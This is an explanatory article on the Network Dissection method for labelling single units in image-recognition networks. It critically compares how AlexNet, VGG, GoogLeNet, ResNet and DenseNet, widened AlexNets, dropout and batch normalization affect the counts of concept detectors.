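# How architecture, layer width, dropout and batch normalization affect the interpretability of single units in image networks

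## How a unit is scored as a concept detector

An image-recognition network takes in a photograph as a grid of pixel values and returns a label, such as "kitchen" or "golden retriever". Between the pixels and the label are layers of simple computing elements, called units, whose settings are learned in training. The photographs that activate a unit most strongly sometimes all contain the same nameable thing, such as a table lamp or a staircase. Other units respond to mixtures that nobody can name. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Network Dissection, a method that automatically labels a unit with a word where one fits, so that researchers can count how many such units a network has.

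More accurate networks did not always have more units that detect a nameable concept. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) trained AlexNet, an early and much-studied image network, to recognise 205 kinds of scene, then trained a variant with batch normalization, a rescaling step added mainly to speed up training. The variant's first guess was right for 50.5% of held-out photographs, against 50.0% for the original, but it had clearly fewer concept-detecting units. Whether that loss matters depends on what the count measures.

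### Units and activation maps

Here, a "unit" is one channel of a convolutional layer, meaning one filter and the grid of numbers it produces. The layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and at each position a filter computes a weighted sum of the values in its window. These sums, laid out by position, form the filter's grid. A function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number with zero. The resulting grid is the unit's activation map for the input photograph. A large number in the map means that the unit responds strongly to what the photograph shows in the corresponding area, called that position's receptive field.

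The maps are coarse in the late layers, which contain most of the units that respond to whole objects. The last convolutional stage of GoogLeNet turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,024 maps of 7 by 7 numbers each (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014, *Going deeper with convolutions*), so neighbouring numbers in a map lie 32 pixels apart in the photograph. AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units. In a version trained on scenes, unit 13 responds to lamps, unit 53 to stairways and unit 215 to castles, as Bau and colleagues show on the method's project page.

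### From activation map to label

To test whether unit 13 is a lamp detector without asking a person to judge, the method needs photographs in which the lamps are already marked. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one, Broden, with 63,305 images and 1,197 visual concepts. The concepts are colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the full image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

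The method then treats each unit as a crude image segmenter. It runs all of Broden through the trained network, without further training, and collects the unit's activation maps. Across all the values in these maps, it finds the threshold $T_k$ that unit $k$ exceeds only 0.5% of the time. Because each unit has its own threshold, the overall scale of its activations doesn't affect its score. If they were all ten times larger, the threshold would be ten times larger too.

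The coarse activation map next has to be brought up to the size of the labelled image. The method does this by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between neighbouring points of the map, and it anchors each point at the centre of its receptive field. All pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$ form the unit's mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$. With $L_c(x)$ for the pixels that carry the label $c$, the score of unit $k$ for concept $c$ is the intersection over union, or IoU:

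$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts pixels that are both in the mask and labelled $c$, and the denominator counts pixels that meet at least one of these conditions. Both sums run over the whole collection before the division, so a high overlap in a single image is not enough to make a unit a detector. The sums leave out images that have no label of the same category as $c$, so that an image without texture labels, for instance, does not count against a texture detector.

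A unit is a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. Many units exceed this threshold for more than one concept, in which case the method keeps only the label with the highest score.

In an invented example, a dataset has 1,000 images of 100 by 100 pixels, or ten million pixels in all, and every image has labels of every category. The mask of one unit covers the top 0.5%, or 50,000 pixels. Three concepts overlap with it as follows.

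| Concept (invented) | Labelled pixels | In mask and labelled | In mask or labelled | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 80,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 | 0.18 | passes, becomes the label |
| ceiling | 60,000 | 5,000 | 105,000 | 0.048 | passes, dropped |
| white | 1,500,000 | 40,000 | 1,510,000 | 0.026 | fails |

The unit counts as a lamp detector, even though only two fifths of its mask falls on lamps and four fifths falls on white areas. White scores too low because it covers thirty times the area of the mask, which makes the union in the denominator much larger than the overlap.

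The cutoff of 0.04 is easier to reach for small concepts than for large ones. If a concept covers as many pixels as the mask, an overlap of about 8% of the mask is enough to pass. If it covers an eighth of all pixels or more, no unit can pass for it as long as the mask covers 0.5% of the area. The small mask also keeps published scores well below 1. The example units on the project page, which Bau and colleagues picked because they look good, score between 0.058 and 0.293.

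Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU cutoff changes the number of detectors in every network but not the networks' ranking. The activation threshold has a larger effect on which labels units receive. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, varied the share of activations above the threshold from 0.25% to 4%. Below 0.5%, the method found fewer objects. Above 0.5%, it began to assign generic labels, mostly colours and textures. A unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses were both labelled "brown" when the threshold was loose enough. Both units do respond to brown, weakly and generally, but the strict threshold isolates the responses that distinguish them. The label therefore describes only the strongest half per cent of a unit's responses.

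Some interpretable units get no label at all. Zhou and colleagues list the main reasons:

- Broden has no word for the concept, as with "the corner of a room".
- The unit is pickier than the vocabulary. A detector for the legs of wooden stools overlaps poorly with everything that Broden calls a chair.
- Several units represent a concept jointly, and none of them matches it alone.
- The unit's response is not centred in its receptive field, so the enlarged map lies a few pixels off target.

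A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a unit means nothing to a person.

### Total detectors, unique detectors, detector ratio

Once each unit in a layer has a label or none, the method can count either the units that detect a concept or the different concepts they detect. Zhou's slides, also titled *Network Dissection*, give both counts for objects in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories. Of its 256 units, 81 detect an object, but they cover only 40 different objects because several units often share a label. For example, units 144 and 200 both detect mountains, with scores of 0.13 and 0.11.

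In the AlexNet example, a total of 81 units are detectors, and they detect 40 different concepts. These 40 concepts are called *unique detectors*, a slightly misleading name, since it counts concepts rather than units. Dividing their number by the number of units in the layer gives the *detector ratio*, here 40/256 or about 16%. These figures cover only objects; the published comparisons of whole layers also include scenes, parts, materials, textures and colours. Some of the other 175 units detect something other than an object, and the rest got no label.

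The measures do not always rise together. If a layer that already detects mountains gains ten more mountain detectors, its total rises but its number of unique detectors stays the same. Doubling a layer's size and picking up only a few new concepts raises the number of unique detectors but lowers the ratio. Zhou and colleagues chose the number of unique detectors as their main measure because it reflects how varied the detected concepts are.

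### How well the labels match human judgement

A unit's IoU with a concept can exceed 0.04, yet a person looking at the unit might describe it differently. Bau and colleagues therefore compared the labels with human judgment, using an AlexNet trained on scenes and paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They started from descriptions that people had written for each unit in an earlier study. Raters first confirmed which of these descriptions were valid, which left 194 of the 256 conv5 units as interpretable. For each of those units, raters then saw fifteen images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and voted on whether a given word or phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from people and some from Network Dissection, and raters saw them in random order without knowing the source.

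At conv5 the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones, compared with 37% and 82% in the first layer. Early layers respond to simple patterns, and Broden often has too few colours and textures to describe them.

Acceptance of the automatic labels varied considerably between kinds of concept. At conv5, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels on object units. On scene units they accepted 86%, compared with only 81% of the human descriptions. On texture units they accepted 39% of the automatic labels and 96% of the human descriptions. There were just 23 texture units, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a comparison between networks that depends on texture detectors uses the method's least reliable labels. Some disagreements are near misses. For example, human annotators described one unit in the fourth layer as responding to windows, and the algorithm labelled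 it "chequered".

The 71% success rate also covers only units that people could already describe, since the 62 others were not tested. Raters saw only the patches that activated each unit most strongly, and had to agree only that the phrase fitted most of them, so the test doesn't show whether a unit also responds, less strongly, to other things.

### What happens when the units are rotated

A more basic worry about scoring units one at a time is that they may be an arbitrary choice of axes. The 256 activations at one position of conv5 are a point in a 256-dimensional space with the units as its axes, and nothing in the network's task obviously makes those axes special. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and others reported that a single unit is no more interpretable than a random mixture of units. If that were right, counting detectors would be slightly odd, because any other set of axes would give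 about the same count.

Bau and colleagues put it to the test by rotating the axes. A rotation replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all the old ones, in such a way that distances and angles in the space stay the same. In a layer with just two units, where $a$ responds to lamps and $b$ to dogs, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

$$a' = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b' = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

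Now $a'$ responds to both lamps and dogs, and neither new unit is a clean detector. But no information is lost, since $(a'+b')/\sqrt{2}$ equals $a$.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation $Q$ to the real layer's 256 dimensions and scored the resulting mixtures as if they were units. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the angle. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each on an AlexNet trained on scenes and one trained on objects, and the count dropped in both. These results are evidence against the idea that all directions are equally interpretable. Training seems to align concepts at least partly with individual units.

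Rotating the conv5 activations doesn't change accuracy if the later layers undo the rotation. If $g$ stands for the layers after conv5, a network that applies $g(Q^T r)$ to the rotated activations $r$ gives exactly the same answers as the original. This network is given the inverse rotation, so Zhou and colleagues also tested whether later layers could learn from rotated activations. They took an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3%, froze everything up to the pooling step after conv5, then reset and retrained the later layers. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the frozen activations rotated and 51.9% with them unrotated. The gap of 0.2 points is small compared with what either network gained from retraining.

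The number of detectors therefore measures how well concepts line up with single units, and it can fall by four fifths while the layer holds the same information. Two networks can thus be equally accurate even if one has fewer detectors, though the rotation experiment alone does not explain why batch normalization would reduce the number.

### Dropout and batch normalization

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples but poorly on new ones. Each time the network processes a training example, every unit in the chosen layers has a 50% chance of being switched off, so a unit cannot rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes. At test time all units are on, and their outgoing weights are halved to compensate.

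One might expect dropout to make single units easier to interpret, and Hinton and colleagues thought they saw this in a small network for handwritten digits. Its first-layer features looked like pen strokes with dropout and were hard to interpret without it. But they judged this by eye, on a different kind of network. In the standard AlexNet, dropout acts on the fully connected layers after conv5, where every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. It does not switch off the convolutional units.

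Batch normalization works on the numbers that a layer produces. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, insert it just before the ReLU. Training proceeds in batches of images, and for each channel $k$ the method takes the mean $\mu_k$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ over all images in the batch and all positions in the map. With a batch of 32 images and maps of 7 by 7, for example, that makes 1,568 values per channel. It then computes

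$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma_k \hat{x} + \beta_k$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first step gives each channel a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The second rescales and shifts it by $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$, which the network learns along with its other weights, so that training can undo the normalization wherever that helps. After training, fixed averages replace the batch statistics, and all that remains is one multiplication and one addition per channel.

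Ioffe and Szegedy considered whitening, a more thorough treatment that also removes correlations between channels, but rejected it because it required too much computation. Their method instead normalizes each channel separately. They wanted to speed up training, and adding batch normalization alone let an image network reach its old accuracy in less than half the training steps. Its best accuracy also rose from 72.2% to 72.7%. They found that batch normalization has some of the same effect as dropout, because each image's activations depend slightly on the other images in its batch. In their network, they could reduce or remove dropout.

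### Five architectures

AlexNet is the oldest of the networks that the 2017 studies compared and has the fewest layers. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, built it with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, with about 60 million weights in total. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by the object each shows. Bau and colleagues also used versions trained on Places, whose labels name scenes such as "kitchen" or "coast".

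Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built deeper networks with a plain design. Their VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers, all with 3 by 3 filters, and three fully connected layers. Three such filters in a row cover as much of the image as one 7 by 7 filter and use fewer weights. GoogLeNet, from the same year, has 22 layers. Its building block, the Inception module, runs filters of several sizes side by side and joins their outputs into one list of channels. Szegedy and colleagues report that GoogLeNet has a twelfth as many weights as AlexNet.

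Very deep networks are hard to train. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet to address this. In ResNet, a group of layers learns only a correction to its own input, which made it possible to train networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet. In DenseNet, introduced in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016), every layer receives the activation maps of all the layers before it.

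In these networks, the method scores the last convolutional layer, which has 256 units in AlexNet, 512 in VGG-16 and 1,024 in GoogLeNet. Zhou and colleagues concede that a count of unique detectors may favour the larger networks.

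## AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet compared

The architecture comparison covers fifteen trained networks, plus an AlexNet with random weights as a baseline. Zhou and colleagues used three sets of training photographs: ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object classes), Places205 (2.4 million in 205 scene classes) and Places365 (1.6 million in 365 scene classes). AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet each have three versions, one per set. AlexNet and VGG-16 also have a "hybrid" version trained on ImageNet and Places365 together. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 have only an ImageNet version and a Places365 version.

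The comparison covers only the last convolutional layer of each network. ResNet-152 has 2,048 units there, eight times as many as AlexNet, which complicates any comparison of counts. DenseNet-161 must have more than a thousand, since slides by Bau and colleagues show a unit numbered 1016.

### The order by unique detectors

ResNet has the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues reported this order for ResNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and Zhou and colleagues later added DenseNet in second place. Both studies found more unique detectors in networks trained on Places than in those trained on ImageNet.

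These results are shown as bar charts without printed values, so for most of the networks only the order is known. In the chart by Bau and colleagues, the bars seem to run from tallest to shortest. The two ResNets come first, with the Places365 version ahead. Next are the three VGGs whose training included Places photographs, then all three GoogLeNets, then the VGG trained on ImageNet alone. The four trained AlexNets follow, and the untrained one is last. VGG therefore seems to lead GoogLeNet only among networks trained on Places, while GoogLeNet is ahead among those trained on ImageNet alone. Adding ImageNet to Places brought no clear gain, since each hybrid network falls between the two Places versions of the same architecture.

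*Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (Zhou, Bau and Torralba, 2017) gives exact object counts for AlexNet and ResNet above its charts of which objects each network detects. The detector ratio in the last column is calculated from these counts and the layer sizes.

| Network | Training set | Units in layer | Object detectors | Unique object detectors | Detector ratio, objects only |
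|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 | 8.2% |
| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 | 40 | 15.6% |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 | 3.7% |
| ResNet | Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 | 4.1% |

When trained on Places, ResNet has almost ten times as many object detectors as AlexNet, but they detect only about twice as many different objects. On average, nine ResNet units share each object label, compared with two in AlexNet.

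### Why Places gives more than ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage of Places to scenes being made up of objects. A kitchen contains a stove, a sink and cupboards, so a network that has to recognise kitchens benefits from detecting several objects, none of which appears in its training labels. They also trained an 18-layer ResNet from scratch to caption photographs, and many object detectors emerged there too. This fits the explanation, since captions often mention several objects, but there was no matching ImageNet network to compare it with.

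The effect of Places training depends on the network. In AlexNet, it almost doubles the number of different objects detected, from 21 to 40. In ResNet, that number rises only from 75 to 84, and the total number of object detectors falls from 858 to 774. Zhou and colleagues write that scene training produces more object detectors when the architecture stays the same, but for ResNet this is true only of the number of different objects detected.

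Part of the difference may come from Broden's vocabulary. In both networks trained on ImageNet, "dog" is the most common object label. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes for dog breeds, but Broden has only the label "dog". If one unit responds to poodles and another to terriers, they add two to the total number of detectors but only one to the number of unique detectors. The number of unique detectors may therefore miss distinctions that an ImageNet network has learned. Broden suits a network trained on Places better, because 468 of its labels name scenes and many of its object labels come from ADE, a collection of labelled scene photographs.

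The training task can also greatly affect interpretability within a single architecture. Zhou and colleagues scored networks, nearly all based on AlexNet, that had learned without human labels, for example by colouring grey photographs or putting shuffled pieces of an image in order. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The colouring network, which took grey images as input, had almost no colour detectors. None scored close to the AlexNets trained on ImageNet or Places, according to Bau and colleagues. A ranking of architectures therefore holds only for a given kind of training.

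### The order by detector ratio

Zhou and colleagues report that VGG has the highest detector ratio, but they give no values for the other networks. The object counts above show that using the ratio can reverse a ranking. After Places training, ResNet detects 84 objects with 2,048 units and AlexNet detects 40 with 256, so AlexNet's ratio is almost four times as high.

Zhou and colleagues rank the networks by unique detectors, but both measures depend on the size of the layer.

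Each unit keeps only its best label, so a layer of $N$ units cannot have more than $N$ unique detectors. It also cannot have more than 1,197, the number of concepts in Broden. The highest possible number of unique detectors $U$ and the highest possible ratio are therefore

$$U_{\max} = \min(N, 1197), \qquad \frac{U_{\max}}{N} = \min\left(1, \frac{1197}{N}\right)$$

AlexNet can have at most 256 unique detectors, VGG 512, GoogLeNet 1,024 and ResNet 1,197, so larger networks can score higher on this count. The ratio of unique detectors to units puts ResNet at a disadvantage instead. AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet could all reach 100%, but ResNet could not exceed 58%, even if every unit were a perfect detector and the labels overlapped as little as possible.

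No network comes near these limits. The axis of Bau and colleagues' chart ends at 350 unique detectors, which would be 17% of ResNet's units. The limits still show the direction of each bias, and repeated labels produce the same bias long before a layer reaches its limit. As a layer gets larger, each additional detector is more likely to repeat a concept that another unit already covers, which lowers the ratio.

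Some rough arithmetic shows how much of ResNet's lead could come from its size. Take the ResNet trained on Places and pick 256 of its 2,048 units at random, so that the sample is as large as AlexNet's whole layer. On average, the sample contains one eighth of the 774 object detectors, or about 97. Suppose the 774 detectors divide evenly among the 84 objects, with about 9.2 units for each. The sample then misses a given object with probability

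$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{9.2} \approx 0.29$$

and covers about 59 objects. An uneven division would lower this average, because the sample would repeat the common objects and miss more of the rare ones. AlexNet's 256 units cover 40 objects. At equal size, ResNet's lead of 44 objects would shrink to 19 at most. For the networks trained on ImageNet, the same calculation gives at most 59 objects for the ResNet sample and 21 for AlexNet, so there the lead could be as large as 38.

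This calculation corrects only for the number of units counted. A ResNet trained with just 256 units in its last layer might divide its concepts differently. Bau and colleagues tested the effect of size more directly by widening AlexNet.

VGG beats AlexNet on both the number of unique detectors and the ratio, even though the ratio puts VGG's larger layer at a disadvantage. With Places training, VGG also beats GoogLeNet on both measures, even though GoogLeNet has twice as many units, which gives it an advantage in the number of unique detectors. ResNet's lead over VGG is much less secure than these, because ResNet leads on one measure and trails on the other.

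### Many detectors and good detectors

Neither measure accounts for how well a unit detects its concept, so a unit with an IoU of 0.05 counts as much as one with an IoU of 0.25. If concepts with many detectors also had better ones, the total would give a rough indication of quality.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the two ResNet-152 networks detect an object better when more units detect it. For every object class with at least one detector, they counted the units that detect it and averaged those units' IoU scores. The correlation was 0.08, which they call weakly positive, but the number of detectors accounts for less than 1% of the variation in average IoU. ResNet's roughly nine units per object are therefore not evidence that it detects those objects well. An average can also hide one very good detector among many weak ones, so using the best unit's IoU for each object could have given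 a different result.

Bau and colleagues searched the convolutional layers of three networks trained on Places365 and show the two units with the highest IoU for each of five objects. The table gives the higher of the two scores.

| Object | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| house | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| dog | 0.216 | 0.203 | 0.205 |
| train | 0.293 | 0.145 | 0.126 |
| plant | 0.126 | 0.139 | 0.086 |
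| airplane | 0.172 | 0.164 | 0.150 |

ResNet has the best unit for every object except plants. GoogLeNet's best unit beats VGG's for four of the five objects, although VGG has more unique detectors after the same training. Five objects are too few to rank the networks, and a larger network has more chances to contain a good unit. Still, the order of GoogLeNet and VGG depends on whether they are compared by how many concepts they cover or by how well their best units match those concepts.

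In the same examples, all ten ResNet units and nine of the ten VGG units come from the network's last convolutional stage. But eight of the ten GoogLeNet units come from inception_4e, two modules before the last one, including the two best detectors for each of house, dog, plant and airplane. Scoring only the last layer may therefore understate what GoogLeNet has learned, which could explain some of its low ranking.

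### Does depth make units interpretable?

After ranking the networks, Bau and colleagues wrote that deeper architectures "appear to allow greater interpretability". Zhou and colleagues were also cautious at first, noting that architectures differ in the structure of individual layers as well as in depth. Later in the paper, when introducing the widening experiment, they stated without reservation that interpretability increases with depth.

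In eight of the ten possible pairs among the five networks, the deeper network has more unique detectors. The exceptions are GoogLeNet, which has fewer than the shallower VGG, and DenseNet-161, which has fewer than the shallower ResNet-152. However, the networks also differ in several ways other than depth.

| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with weights | 8 | 16 | 22 | 152 | 161 |
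| Units in the scored layer | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | over 1,000 |
| Size of its activation maps | 13 × 13 | 14 × 14 | 7 × 7 | 7 × 7 | 7 × 7 |
| Skip connections | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Batch normalization | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| What follows the last convolutional layer | fully connected layers | fully connected layers | average of each map | average of each map | average of each map |

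The number of units is the most serious problem because both depth and the size of the last layer increase from AlexNet to VGG to GoogLeNet to ResNet. The two explanations therefore predict the same ranking, and both are wrong about VGG and GoogLeNet when the training set is Places. Accuracy follows the same order. In the slides *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, the error rate on the image-recognition benchmark falls from 15.3% for AlexNet to 8.5% for VGG, 7.8% for GoogLeNet and 4.4% for ResNet. Because all three properties increase together across these four networks, the ranking can't show which of them matters.

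The deeper networks are probably at a disadvantage because their activation maps are smaller. Neighbouring activations are 32 pixels apart in a 7 by 7 map but only 16 apart in VGG's 14 by 14 maps, so an enlarged 7 by 7 map follows the outline of a small object less closely. This could lower IoU scores in GoogLeNet, ResNet and DenseNet, especially for small objects and object parts. It may be one reason VGG does well for its size and GoogLeNet's best detectors are mostly in inception_4e, whose maps are also 14 by 14. It cannot explain why ResNet leads, since ResNet also has 7 by 7 maps.

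ResNet and DenseNet have skip connections, which let information bypass layers. Each ResNet block adds its output to its input, so each channel of the scored layer is a sum of contributions from several blocks, whereas a unit in AlexNet's conv5 is the output of a single filter. DenseNet instead passes on the maps of earlier layers unchanged, alongside the new ones. Either design might help keep a concept on the same channel from one layer to the next, but this comparison can't test that, because ResNet and DenseNet are also far deeper than the other networks.

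Both networks also use batch normalization. That makes their lead harder to explain, since batch normalization lowered the count in AlexNet.

The last row of the table concerns how each network uses its units. GoogLeNet, ResNet and DenseNet average each activation map to a single number and compute each class score as a weighted sum of these averages, so every unit directly affects every class score. In AlexNet and VGG, fully connected layers first mix the values from all units and positions. A direct effect on the class scores might encourage units to respond to something recognisable, but VGG's high ratio shows that units can become detectors without it.

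### What the layer-by-layer comparison adds

Zhou and colleagues also scored all five convolutional layers of AlexNet and selected layers of VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on Places365. In each network, the later layers had more object and scene detectors than the earlier ones. From this they conclude that greater network depth encourages more complex concepts to emerge.

The finding within each network is convincing, and layer size does not explain it. The human ratings of the AlexNet trained on Places205 provide a check on the effect of size, because its second and fifth convolutional layers both have 256 units. The table shows how many units in each layer had a description that raters accepted, grouped by the kind of thing described.

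| Kind of description | Second layer (256 units) | Fifth layer (256 units) |
|---|---|---|
| colour | 45 | 12 |
| texture | 53 | 23 |
| material | 2 | 8 |
| part | 0 | 16 |
| object | 22 | 114 |
| scene | 4 | 21 |

The fifth layer has the same number of units as the second, but five times as many object units and less than half as many texture units. People assigned these labels, so the result does not depend on Broden's vocabulary or the IoU threshold. It fits the way convolutional networks work, because a unit in a late layer receives input from a larger area of the photograph and can combine the patterns that earlier layers have detected.

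The fifth layer of AlexNet has more object detectors than the second, which shows that a layer's position within a network matters. It does not follow that the last layer of a 152-layer network will have more than the last layer of a 16-layer network, since both have to supply what the classifier needs to tell the same scenes apart. GoogLeNet's later layers have more object and scene detectors than its early ones, as in the other networks, yet after Places training its last layer has fewer unique detectors than that of the shallower VGG.

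A cleaner test would change only the depth. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, for example, both end in a layer of 2,048 units with 7 by 7 maps, and both use skip connections and batch normalization. If ResNet-152 had clearly more unique detectors after the same training, depth would be a much better explanation. The 2017 architecture comparison includes only ResNet-152 of the two, so it supports the narrower claim that the deepest networks it covers have the most unique detectors and also some of the largest layers.

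### Whether the order has held since

Adding DenseNet did not change the order of the other four networks, but this second report came from largely the same researchers using the same method. Bau and colleagues published an updated version of the method in 2020, along with experiments on what individual units contribute to a network's output. The only scene classifier they examined was a VGG-16 trained on Places365, so their results cannot confirm or overturn a ranking of architectures. The ranking of all five still rests on the 2017 measurements, which used one trained network for most combinations of architecture and training set. Chance differences between training runs seem to matter little for AlexNet, since Zhou and colleagues found similar counts when they retrained it from different random starting weights. They report no such repeats for the other four networks, where some gaps in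 the ranking may be small enough for a second run to reverse.

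## Widening the last layers of AlexNet

The ranking of architectures cannot separate the effect of depth from that of layer size. Bau and colleagues also ran an experiment, which they called preliminary, that gave AlexNet more units but kept its five convolutional layers. They noted that researchers had studied width less than depth, partly because extra convolutional units need a lot of computation and usually add little accuracy. In 2016, however, Sergey Zagoruyko and Nikos Komodakis showed that a carefully designed wide ResNet could be more accurate than thinner, deeper ones.

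### Two wider versions of AlexNet

In the standard AlexNet, conv5 outputs 256 maps of 13 by 13 numbers. A pooling step then shrinks each map to 6 by 6 by keeping only the largest value in each window. The resulting 9,216 numbers pass through two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each, and a final layer computes one score per scene category. The layers after conv5 have about 56 million weights, more than nine tenths of the network's total.

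The first wide version, AlexNet-GAP-Wide, changes this in four steps. It drops the two fully connected layers, triples conv5 from 256 to 768 units, reduces each of the 768 maps to its mean, and connects these means directly to the scores for the 365 categories. The third step is global average pooling, the "GAP" in the name. If $a_k(p)$ is the activation of unit $k$ at position $p$, and the map has $P$ positions, then the unit's mean $m_k$ and the score $s_c$ of category $c$ are

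$$m_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} a_k(p), \qquad s_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{768} w_{ck}\, m_k$$

where the weights $w_{ck}$ and the constants $b_c$ come from training. Suppose a lamp unit has an activation of 10 at 13 of the 169 positions and zero elsewhere. Its mean is 130/169, or about 0.77, wherever in the photograph the lamp stands.

The final layer now has only 768 × 365, or about 280,000, weights. If the fully connected layers had stayed, tripling conv5 would have given the first of them 113 million weights, nearly twice as many as the whole original network had. This may be one reason for removing those layers.

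In their extended study, Zhou and colleagues added a second version, AlexNet-GAP-WideAll, which also triples the earlier layers except conv1.

| | Standard AlexNet | GAP-Wide | GAP-WideAll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in conv1 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Units in conv2 | 256 | 256 | 768 |
| Units in conv3 | 384 | 384 | 1,152 |
| Units in conv4 | 384 | 384 | 1,152 |
| Units in conv5 | 256 | 768 | 768 |
| After conv5 | two fully connected layers with dropout, then the final layer | average of each map, then the final layer | average of each map, then the final layer |

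WideAll has many more weights. Each unit in a convolutional layer has weights for every map in the layer before it, so tripling two neighbouring layers multiplies the weights between them by nine.

### More detectors at about the same accuracy

After training on Places365, GAP-Wide was about 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the standard AlexNet, and WideAll was about 0.5 points more accurate. Removing the fully connected layers without adding units tends to lower accuracy by two or three points, so the extra units in GAP-Wide probably made up for most of that loss.

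The number of detectors changed far more than the accuracy. Conv5 of GAP-Wide had many more unique detectors than conv5 of the standard network, and more detectors in total. WideAll had many more unique detectors across its convolutional layers. Both studies show these results in charts without printed values, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

MIT's result page *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* covers a standard AlexNet, with 256 units in conv5, trained on Places205. The ratio of concepts to units is 64/256, or 25%. After further training, the same network had 99 detectors for 61 concepts, according to MIT's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. A difference of three concepts is therefore too small to mean much.

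A layer of 768 units would need 192 unique detectors to keep a ratio of 25%. Even if the number of detected concepts doubled to 128, the ratio would fall to 17%.

Bau and colleagues then widened conv5 to 1,024 and 2,048 units, but the number of unique concepts did not rise significantly. If it stayed the same from 768 to 2,048 units, the detector ratio fell by nearly two thirds. Neither study reports the accuracy of these two networks.

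### What else changed besides width

GAP-Wide has more conv5 units than the standard AlexNet and no fully connected layers, so it also lacks the dropout applied to those layers during training. Any of these three differences could affect the number of detectors.

Losing the dropout is an unlikely cause of the gain, at least for objects, because a standard AlexNet trained without dropout had fewer object detectors, though more texture detectors. Global average pooling is a more serious alternative. In the standard network, only the largest value in each pooling window reaches the later layers, so training has little reason to make a unit respond to all of a lamp once it responds strongly to part of it. With average pooling, each position contributes equally to the mean:

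$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial a_k(p)} = \frac{w_{ck}}{P}$$

Raising the activation at any position where the lamp appears changes the score by the same amount. This could lead units to respond to more of the object, which would raise their IoU and push some past the 0.04 cutoff even if conv5 kept its 256 units. It is unknown whether this happens in AlexNet, but if it does, it would look like an effect of width in this experiment.

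An AlexNet with global average pooling and the usual 256 units in conv5 would separate the two explanations, but neither study reports this control. Comparing it with the standard network would show the effect of removing the fully connected layers and their dropout, and comparing it with GAP-Wide would show the effect of the extra 512 units. The control would take little compute, since its final layer needs only about 93,000 weights.

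| | 256 units in conv5 | 768 units in conv5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers, dropout | standard AlexNet | not reported |
| Fully connected layers, no dropout | trained on Places205 only | not reported |
| Global average pooling | not reported | GAP-Wide |

The networks with 768, 1,024 and 2,048 units share the same design after conv5, so comparing them is a partial control in which only the width changes. That comparison found no significant gain. The evidence that width alone raises the count in conv5 therefore comes entirely from the step from 256 to 768 units, where the other changes were also made.

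The results for the earlier layers give more support to an effect of width. Zhou and colleagues report a gain for GAP-Wide at conv5, the layer it widened, and for WideAll across the convolutional layers. If the gains came only from removing the fully connected layers, conv2 to conv4 should also have gained in GAP-Wide, where their size did not change. They seem to have gained only when widened, which suggests that width has some effect, although average pooling might act less strongly on layers further from the output.

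### Why the count levelled off

Bau and colleagues suggest that the plateau may occur because AlexNet has a limited capacity to separate the factors that explain an image, or because scene recognition benefits from only a limited number of separate concepts. Broden's limited vocabulary could also explain the plateau.

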